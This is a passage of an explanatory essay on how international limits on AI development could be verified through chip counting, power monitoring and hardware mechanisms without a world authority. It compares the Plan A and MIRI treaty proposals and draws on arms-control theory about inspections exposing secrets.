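# Verifying Limits on AI by Automated Monitoring, Without a Powerful World Authority

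## What a verifier of AI limits checks, and what makes it narrow

Verification is how one party to an agreement gains evidence that another is keeping to it. Arms control has long depended on it, and researchers now propose something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI agreement might cap the size of the systems that companies and states build, require a licence to start building very large ones, or forbid particular uses. A world authority with powers over states and their citizens could enforce such rules. The alternative is a much smaller body that would use sensors, tamper-evident hardware and AI-run analysis to check compliance, and would have no say in anything else. Engineers disagree about whether the equipment can do this, and critics doubt that the body would stay small.

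The word "verification" covers two different jobs. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the UN, defines it as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. That includes the case in which a company wants to show that it ran the safety tests it promised. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, assume instead that one side is hiding something. They ask for warning signs that are both early (before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage) and reliable (a violation would very probably come to light). In both cases, the prover is the party whose computing is under scrutiny, and the verifier is the party that demands the evidence. A prover with nothing to hide has reasons to help, but a covert project, meaning AI development that a state or company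 conceals from the verifier, offers no help. A method that works well for an honest prover may therefore be useless against a covert project.

### Why large AI work leaves physical traces

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, which is the processing power used to build or run an AI system. People usually count compute in chips, chip-hours or floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training builds or changes a model, and training the largest models takes an enormous number of these steps in one long effort. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a user's question. Each answer needs little compute, but a popular service produces a great many.

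Training on this scale is hard to do discreetly. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format. At that speed, a single chip would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. Ten thousand chips could finish in under twelve days if they never idled, though in practice they would take a good deal longer. Each chip draws several hundred watts, so the group needs megawatts of power and cooling equipment, as well as fast cables between the chips. Someone has to buy, ship and house all this equipment and connect it to a power supply.

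Data and algorithms leave no such trail because they are so easy to copy. This is the main reason the UN Scientific Advisory Board regards compute as one of the most promising things to check. Developers need it to build the most capable models, and the Board reports that the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Outsiders can measure compute, and it can be withheld, unlike an algorithm that has leaked. The supply is also concentrated in a few companies, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

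An outside observer can see a building and its power use. Large chillers in a satellite image suggest a data centre, but an analyst can tell very little from them about whether the work inside is training, inference or a weather forecast. Examining the model itself would be more direct, but the Board judges present techniques for understanding the inner workings of AI systems inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. A verifier therefore starts from chips, power and records of work, and has to infer the rest. How good the inference is depends on the rule. An inspector can check a cap on the number of chips at a site almost directly, by counting, but has to infer much more to check a ban on some kind of training data or on one military use.

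### From declaration to response

Any verification regime involves the same steps. Parties declare what they have and what they are doing, someone monitors for departures from those declarations, inspectors look into doubtful cases, someone judges what the evidence shows, and the other parties respond. Machines are much better suited to some of these steps than to others.

Declaration is largely bookkeeping. In one scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check the notice before granting access. Software can do most of this matching. It can also stop a prover from changing its account later by using a cryptographic commitment. The prover signs and hands over a short fingerprint of a record in advance, which fixes the record's content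 without revealing it.

Monitoring is where automation looks most natural. Wasil and colleagues identify ten methods for detecting violations and sort them by whose consent they require, which turns out to be a useful way to think about intrusion as well:

| Consent needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
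| The suspected state's | Inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers |
| That of the hardware makers, through rules on chip design | Tracking of chip location, automatic reports from chips on unauthorised use |

Machine learning already helps analysts classify satellite images in nuclear monitoring, and the same techniques could pick out probable data centres. At the data centres themselves, the Board suggests tamper-detecting power meters and monitors of the traffic between chips, which engineers could add to existing machines. These devices would produce attestations, which are signed statements by a device about its identity, location or activity. They would record how much energy a chip draws and how it communicates, but they cannot attest to what it computes.

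Inspection fills some of that gap, and machines would partly replace the inspectors. A network tap copies the traffic on a data-centre cable so that the work can be recorded. Recomputation means rerunning a declared piece of work to see whether it gives the recorded result. Both are attractive because they could answer a question about a site without a foreign expert reading the code. But inspectors also talk to people, which no sensor does. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with staff because a determined state could otherwise keep its employees from contacting the verifying authority.

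Judging whether a site has breached an agreement is harder to automate. Suppose a site that has declared only inference shows a pattern of power use typical of training for nine days. Software could estimate how often honest sites produce such a pattern, but whether it amounts to a breach also depends on the wording of the agreement, the operator's explanation, and how much error the parties will tolerate before accusing one another. The measurements are also open to dispute. Wasil and colleagues think energy data could yield a reasonable estimate of a facility's total operations, but warn that coarse readings may reveal only large violations.

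Governments have traditionally decided how to respond to a violation, whether by protest, sanctions or withdrawal from the treaty. For AI, the response could be automated. Because an owner can be denied compute, a chip could be made to stop working without a valid licence, and a cloud provider could cut off an uncertified customer. Functions built into or attached to a chip that report on, limit or disable its use are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. Automating the earlier steps of verification saves labour and may protect secrets, but automating the response gives whoever sets the conditions direct control over the prover's computers, which ordinary inspectors have never had.

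Much of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that rival states would trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts think hardware-enabled verification could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Any early agreements would therefore have to rely on older methods such as self-reporting and audit trails.

### Four limits

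A narrow verifier is a body, or an arrangement between states, with limits on which activity it checks, what data it collects, which findings it discloses, and what it can do about a breach. A body with general powers, by contrast, can make law on any subject, police people directly, and decide how far its own authority extends. People who worry that AI safety will require broad international sovereignty usually have something like these powers in mind.

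A verifier that was narrow in every respect might check only whether any declared site has carried out a training run above an agreed number of operations. It would receive signed totals of chip-hours and energy, but no code, model or user data. It would report to the parties only whether the evidence is consistent with a declaration, inconsistent with it, or insufficient to decide, and it would have no power to act on an inconsistency beyond reporting it.

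A verifier can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. A body that copies all the traffic in a data centre and publishes a single yes or no discloses very little but holds a great deal. It also matters whether a limit rests on a promise or on the design of the equipment. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, lets a developer and an evaluator run code that both have reviewed on inputs that each keeps private. Neither learns more than the result, so neither has to promise not to look. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that this protection is probably not secure against everything a state could try, so even a limit by design depends on how secure the equipment is.

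Four kinds of arrangement illustrate the range.

| Arrangement | Activity checked | Data collected | Findings disclosed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states checking each other | What their agreement covers | Agreed exchanges, plus whatever each side gathers by satellite or espionage | At each state's discretion | Protest, retaliation or withdrawal by either state |
| Technical secretariat | Declared sites | Declarations and instrument readings | Technical reports to the member states | None beyond reporting |
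| Inspectorate with rights of entry | Declared sites and suspected ones | The same, plus documents, interviews and observations on site | Reports to the member states, sometimes to the public | Demands for access; referral of breaches to governments |
| World authority that enforces | Whatever its rules cover | Whatever enforcement requires | At its own discretion | Penalties, seizure or shutdown of hardware, possibly force |

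The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, belongs roughly in the third row. Powers grow from the top of the table to the bottom, but intrusion does not grow in step with them. Two states that check each other create no new institution, but they may use espionage, which Wasil and colleagues mention as one way to obtain data on a power grid, and no agreed limit applies to what espionage collects. A secretariat with well-designed instruments could easily learn less. An enforcing authority, in the last row, would not necessarily have general powers, since states could in principle confine it to AI. But AI is now used in most of the economy, so that limit would not restrict the authority much if it could decide for itself what counts as an AI matter.

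### How a narrow verifier could stop being narrow

A verifier may have to watch more and more just to keep doing the same job. Wasil and colleagues describe a way to evade each verification method that does not need the state's consent. A state could bury a data centre or pump its heat into a large body of water, place it inside a power plant to mask its electricity use, buy through shell companies, and rely on older or domestically made chips that never cross a border. They propose combining imperfect methods so that each covers gaps in the others. This is sensible for catching cheats, but it also makes every new trick a reason to collect another kind of data. The rules may widen too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of things that could be verified includes the number of chips in use, training data, and whether a system is used in health care, finance or the military. Checking the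 last of these would mean monitoring the users of AI as well as its builders. But a rule that covers only very large training runs might stay enforceable with a few coarse measurements, provided that small or scattered computing cannot achieve the same results.

Another danger is capture, in which someone takes control of the verifier or its equipment. The Board says several countries need to audit the hardware and software together, so that each can be confident that no one has planted a back door. Joint auditing protects against tampering by one party, but less against a government that openly controls the equipment on its own territory, or a coalition that controls the verifier and decides who counts as certified. The Board mentions that a licensing system could restrict compute to certified developers from participating jurisdictions. It presents this as an incentive to comply, but a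 country left outside would see it as exclusion.

The remaining danger is that a verifier that can only report may change nothing, because it depends on governments being willing to respond, and a violator close to a decisive advantage may not care about a protest. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to future work, as does much of the technical writing. Giving the verifier force of its own, or building the penalty into the chips, would strengthen enforcement but remove the fourth limit. Reports do have effects, though, where states have their own means of responding. A government that learns early of a breach can impose sanctions or resume its own programme, and that prospect may be enough to deter violations. This works better for two great powers watching each other than for a small state that has no programme to resume.

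### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no known AI agreement provides for international verification. The closest thing to a forum for such an agreement is the dialogue between the United States and China. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two governments held their first session in September, as part of their trade consultations. That month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on another exchange in November. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, while the Chinese foreign ministry refers to a China-US AI dialogue.

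UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, gave the date of the November exchange as the 27th, but whether the two sides met that day remains unconfirmed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. None of these items requires either side to check on the other.

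The most concrete result of the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would be hard for any verifier to check. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Counting chips can't show whether a human is in the chain of command, and as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In remarks published by The Straits Times before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

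Researchers are further along than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, describes how the two countries could turn shared aims into claims that each can check. It distinguishes verification by oversight, by proof and by infrastructure, and proposes that the two sides develop the tools in ways that both can trust. It also acknowledges that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

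The US and Chinese governments are quarrelling over chips, which a verifier would have to count. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power in third countries. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes the rules as a new source of friction. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that on 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman denounced the American export controls.

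## The case that automated checks can replace broad international powers

Supporters of a narrow verifier would start with the chips that the United States and China are quarrelling over. They argue that a country that limits its own AI work cannot be sure, on its own, that its rival is doing the same. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A world authority could deal with this by giving both countries orders, but supporters of a verifier think it would be enough to give each country information about the other.

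Their reasoning is easiest to follow as a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison that Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also use in their Oxford-led report of July 2025. Each side would rather see both hold back than both race, but each is afraid of being the only one to hold back. Reliable information lets a state make its restraint conditional on the other's. It can safely hold back as long as

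*time to detect a breach + time to respond < time the violator needs to gain a decisive lead.*

This condition does not require a common government, but it fails if detection is slow, if the injured state has no programme of its own to resume, or if AI progress becomes so fast that a few weeks are enough.

### From counting chips to trusting a rival

The argument assumes that dangerous AI work needs a lot of compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would leave smaller users alone. The assumption may not hold for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, and they warn that approaches other than today's deep learning might need far less.

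Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that published a plan for a US-China agreement in July 2026, responded to this worry that month in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that anyone who expects a small hidden cluster to reach superintelligence (AI much better than people at all kinds of thinking) in two years should expect the big declared projects to get there in a few months. This is a good reason to want an agreement quickly, but it doesn't show that checks would work in such a world, as the case for automated checks requires.

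Chips are easier to count than algorithms, and most are in a few places. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some passages of the plan, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, using manufacturers' customer records for those outside the giant sites. The last two figures are the planners' own estimates.

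Smuggling could spoil the chip count. Kokotajlo says it matters less that the United States knows where China's chips are than that China does, because China could then show them to the Americans. If the Chinese government can't locate smuggled chips either, it can't prove it is being honest, even when it is. He would therefore have the United States either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. Inspections would also be uneven, because American companies have most of the chips and would host most of the visits.

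Supporters also need a machine that can test one property of a computation and report nothing else. Harack and colleagues propose building narrow-purpose monitoring hardware for data centres, together with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where software could examine sensitive records without showing them to anyone. They point out that cryptography already supports verification across the internet. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because the certificate a web browser checks shows who controls a site, not what the site's computers are working on. Harack and colleagues call it very challenging to demonstrate that a computation follows a rule.

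If such a machine existed, each government could license, inspect and punish its own companies under its own law, and give the other side enough evidence to show that it was doing so. Better verification has made agreements possible before. Harack and colleagues cite new methods for verifying missiles, which helped bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

### Plan A: national regulators and mutual inspection

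The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story that the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the president elected in 2028 makes a deal with China, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries declare their data centres, take joint control of the supply of new chips, and move nearly all chips into licensed sites that the other side's auditors can inspect. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and everyone can verify what the others are doing. Other countries later join a body called the Consortium. Kokotajlo admits that he and his co-authors "sort of handwave" over how much power each member would have.

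Plan A separates research from service to customers. Data centres that train new models would publish their activity logs, so that rival companies, foreign governments and the public could follow how a company builds its models. Data centres that answer users' queries would keep more privacy, within limits that critics consider weak. Kokotajlo prefers published logs to visits from government auditors, because a company audited once a month would have a month to break the rules, and a few officials might not recognise dangerous training disguised as safety research. Publication would shorten the time needed to detect a breach. The plan is also meant to lengthen the time a violator needs, by letting each side destroy or disable the data centres the other has built since signing.

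The estimated costs are small. Kokotajlo's team expects the initial verification hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The Carnegie Endowment says the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, so even $9 billion would be less than 1.5 per cent of that. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one to two years, though he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. But the team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does happen.

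The plan covers gathering evidence in much more detail than making rules. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company gets promising results with models that keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and eventually agree on a ban. The critic objects that agreements are supposed to replace such contests with procedures, and that governments would hesitate to sign one that had none. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loosely structured deal would significantly improve on the status quo. Even if so, deciding what to allow is a large part of what a world authority would do, and the plan leaves it to pressure between the two strongest members.

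According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, companies could research new algorithms but would have to make them public, and the Consortium would then decide which were too dangerous to use. Alexander describes a ceiling on AI capabilities that the two countries would raise together, and special economic zones, heavily monitored by all parties, that would contain AI-assisted growth so that it did not set off another arms race. Around 2040, the governments would give AI systems they trusted the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. None of this is necessary for checking data centres. Plan A includes it because the plan is meant to cover everything that might go wrong during a long slowdown, and checking data centres deals with only some of that.

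### The MIRI treaty: a verifier that can switch chips off

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement of November 2025 puts a US-China Executive Council in charge, with a technical body below it to coordinate verification. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, while smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low, since by their figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much training compute.

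The draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of AI chips with the processing power of one Nvidia H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could apply to a university laboratory or a fairly small company.

A version of the treaty's article on chip use appears on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Under this article, states would accept continuous on-site verification by a new international agency, whose methods might include:

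- inspectors on site
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network activity
- hardware-enabled mechanisms on the chips, including ones that engineers add later
- operators' declarations of what their chips are doing
- recomputation of declared work at the agency's own facility.

Besides using these six methods of checking, the agency could restrict the speed of chips and the bandwidth between them, to make permitted inference easier to tell apart from prohibited training. It could also restrict the numerical precision of their calculations, to tell AI work from other computing. If it decided that no current method gave enough assurance about some hardware, the owner would have to switch it off while inspectors or instruments confirmed that it stayed off. Under this article, an unclear result could stop work that would usually continue if the verifier could only report.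 This protects better against hidden training, but it gives the agency direct control over other people's computers.

The agreement would also ban some AI research, since better algorithms could make a cap on training ineffective. The coalition would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The proposal estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Against a determined violator, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project.

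Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could misuse the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse, because a private company may build superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people. They suggest safeguards such as multilateral controls and narrowly defined authority. They also acknowledge that the political will for their draft agreement does not exist, and offer a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. Like supporters of a narrow verifier, they believe in counting chips, but they want more than a system that only reports what it finds, because they think a single project anywhere could kill everyone.

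### What the technical reports promise

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared work follows the rules and checking that nobody is doing undeclared work. They describe six largely independent layers that serve both purposes. Security features built into chips would give the clearest view of what the chips do, but a state has little reason to trust chips from a rival's supplier. Network taps and analog sensors, such as power meters, would sit outside the chips, and engineers could fit some versions to existing machines. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little new technology and could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

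Baker and colleagues say that any one of these layers could in principle verify compliance if states implemented it fully. But they expect that a violator could get around the three hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. Among other things, states would need vetted designs for chip security, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and small computing clusters that rivals could guard together. Many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, according to the paper, which is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews.

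Harack and colleagues deliberately assume conditions that make verification hard. They assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. Under these assumptions, they judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to check, which is discouraging for the promise on military AI that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen.

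Estimates of the time required therefore run from Alexander's one or two years to the Oxford report's five, and some experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board consider hardware-enabled verification impossible. The optimistic estimates are also not fully independent of one another. Scher and Miles Brundage are both co-authors of the Oxford report, and Brundage also worked on the RAND paper. Scher and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for comments on their draft. Agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had reached it independently.

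### How narrow the proposals are

The four limits set out earlier give a way to compare them.

| Proposal | Activity checked | Data collected | Findings disclosed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | AI development at first, later also AI-driven industry | Chip locations, activity in nearly all large data centres | Training logs, to everyone | Consortium bans; each side can disable the other's new data centres |
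| MIRI treaty | Training above 10²² FLOP, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, some research | Chip locations, on-site measurements, interviews, intelligence | To the agency and coalition governments | Restricting chips, ordering them off; sanctions and disruption by states |
| Baker and colleagues | Months-long use of thousands of chips | Chip records, traffic, sensor readings, testimony, intelligence | Results of agreed tests | Left to governments, with several parties approving any enforcement through chips |
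| Harack and colleagues | Computing in data centres, including small ones | Records that stay inside jointly trusted hardware | Whether the work complied | Left to the agreement |

None of the four proposals is narrow in every column. The MIRI treaty is openly broad in all of them. Plan A is narrow as an institution because it has no global regulator, but its members would see and decide far more than a verifier needs to. This openness is deliberate. Kokotajlo wants to stop a few companies from secretly choosing the values of powerful AI systems, so disclosing less would defeat one of the plan's purposes.

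The scheme in the Oxford report reveals the least information, but to catch training that developers have spread out, it has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues leave small users alone, but one of their layers is espionage, which is hard to keep narrow. Both proposals are also narrow partly because they leave out the hardest decisions. They describe tools for verifying compliance with existing rules, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that showing whether a technical rule achieves its purpose needs separate work. A group of states could adopt either set of tools without creating a world authority, but it would still have to choose the rules and decide what to do when someone broke them.

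### Engineering claims and political ones

Tests and better data could settle several of the questions behind a narrow verifier: how much compute dangerous work needs, what share of the world's chips investigators could find, whether a device can check one property without leaking others, and whether it can survive tampering by a state. Engineers haven't settled these questions yet, but they know roughly what they would have to build and attack to find out.

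No such test will settle whether the two governments should sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that they would still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the capability thresholds and who inspects sites with military links. Plan A would attract China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks those concessions are the most likely to make Washington refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. In the AI Futures Project's own failure scenarios, negotiations collapse because the United States will not let China verify American compliance.

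Beijing may also not want a deal at all. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts China about eight months behind in model quality and doubts that Chinese leaders would accept such an invasive agreement to avoid falling further back. The plan's author conceded that the case for China signing would be much weaker if it caught up or did not see a small gap as dangerous, but he thought the United States would then have more reason to want one.

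Leaving regulation to national governments also assumes that each will act against its own companies when the evidence shows violations. Algorism calls Plan A the best published blueprint, but considers its weakest link to be conduct rather than technology. Monitoring could show the other side that a government was ignoring violations, but it couldn't make that government act.

Kokotajlo now favours a more modest approach, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. One rule he suggests would require AI companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. Regulators would only have to sort data-centre work into broad categories, and he expects this to need little government capacity. He roughly guesses that the rule would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 per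 cent, but says he hasn't yet worked out the idea in detail.

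## The arms-control objection that checks expose secrets and alarms need judges

When a government sorts its own companies' data-centre work into broad categories, as Kokotajlo suggests, it learns little that it couldn't have demanded anyway. An international agreement would give some of that information to a rival, which might use it. Some political scientists think this risk is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons. Their argument applies even to a verifier with no power to act, because it concerns what the checks reveal.

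### Why no level of access may be acceptable

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle save the money by agreeing on whatever balance of power a race would give them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals rarely do this, is incomplete, because a state can remove the other side's fear by allowing inspections.

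Their model has an arming state, which might build a new weapon, and a monitoring state, which wants to stop it. In each period the arming state can pay a cost *k* to try for the weapon in secret, with probability *λ* of getting it. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability *τ*, which goes up if the arming state admits inspectors. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the arming state will keep to an agreement if

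*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.*

*S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it. The left side is the reward a cheating state expects to lose, since a successful attempt becomes public at once and a failed one is discovered with probability *τ*. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

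Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 5, *G* is 40, *k* is 1, and an attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success in each period. The agreement holds if the monitoring state detects at least 16 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance of success rises to 10 per cent and nothing else changes, the monitoring state must detect at least 56 per cent. Faster AI progress would therefore require closer monitoring, because a covert project would achieve more between readings.

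Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If it were the only requirement, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a violator would arm as quickly as it would without a deal, and the other side would respond no more slowly than without one, so neither would lose by signing.

But access that proves compliance may also show the monitoring state where its rival is weak. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the agreement, and the arming state, expecting this, refuses to open up that far. This is the security requirement, and it sets a maximum. A deal that depends on inspection is therefore possible only if

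*least access that proves compliance ≤ most access that is safe to give.*

If secrets leak quickly as access increases, the least inspection needed to detect cheating is more than a state can safely allow. No level of inspection will then work, even though both states would be better off with a limit.

### What inspectors could have learned

Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein, so an inspector who could confirm that the programmes were over would also have learned how to reach him. The United States was helping his opponents at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction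 as a sign of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open, so spies could keep count and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have kept track of their output. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have shown France how small British stocks of war material had become.

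The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the case that most favours a narrow verifier. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. Later in the decade it proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but decided that the remaining checks were enough. The sensor was only part of the reason, because Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

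These examples come from rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem can't be rare. They are weaker evidence that it was the decisive obstacle in each case, because Coe and Vaynman have to infer officials' motives from the documents, and a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite espionage.

They also describe a possible solution that closely resembles the narrow verifier, in which a third party has full access but reveals only whether a state is complying. This removes the trade-off in principle, but each side must believe that the third party will report the other's cheating and that the other's spies have not infiltrated it, as American spies reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

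### Where AI compute falls

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

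| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: agreements, with many ways to verify them | Warships and aircraft: agreements, which states check by intelligence or limited access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems: almost no agreements |

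Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They claim that technology narrows negotiators' choices, not that it alone decides the outcome.

AI compute's position on the first scale depends on the rule being checked. Under a cap on the number of chips at a site, a large data centre is nearly as easy to check as a missile silo. Under a ban on some kinds of training, it is more like a fermenter, which looks much the same from outside whether it is producing beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Compute ranks high on the second scale. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Compute moves closer to the dead zone as the economy comes to depend more on AI.

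Governments can reduce this problem by keeping restricted activities at separate sites. American and Soviet civilian rockets used much the same technology as missiles, but they launched from centres that looked nothing like missile silos. An AI agreement could likewise confine large training runs to dedicated sites, as Plan A does in part by separating research from service to customers. Inspectors there would see less of other people's business, but they might still see a developer's training methods, which may be the secrets it values most.

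Leaving military sites out of an AI agreement altogether would be harder. Under the nuclear deal between Iran and world powers, inspectors closely monitored reactors and enrichment plants, but not the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice because making nuclear material is slow and requires large plants that are hard to disguise, and because a deal that opened the bases might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept. A military data centre with enough chips, by contrast, could carry out a forbidden training run from start to finish.

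### Three inspections or seven

When both sides accept some access, they still have to agree on how much. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they might also spy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

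Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, uses the episode as a warning to people who design checks on AI. Each number reflected how much remaining doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the gap of four inspections was not the only reason the comprehensive ban failed. But the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

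SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in the preface to a book on verification that total certainty is unobtainable, so the question is what scale of evasion would matter militarily. Experts can narrow the answer, but politicians on either side can then choose the assumptions that suit them. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on geology, construction, and what other traces the digging would leave. Opponents emphasised the conditions that would make cheating easiest, while supporters emphasised those that would make it hardest.

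Daley expects the same argument over compute. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size, mainly so that neither could surprise the other. They would have to decide how large an undeclared run the verifier must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Every hypothetical way of evading the checks would give opponents a reason to call the agreement unverifiable.

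### Better analysis also reads the harmless data

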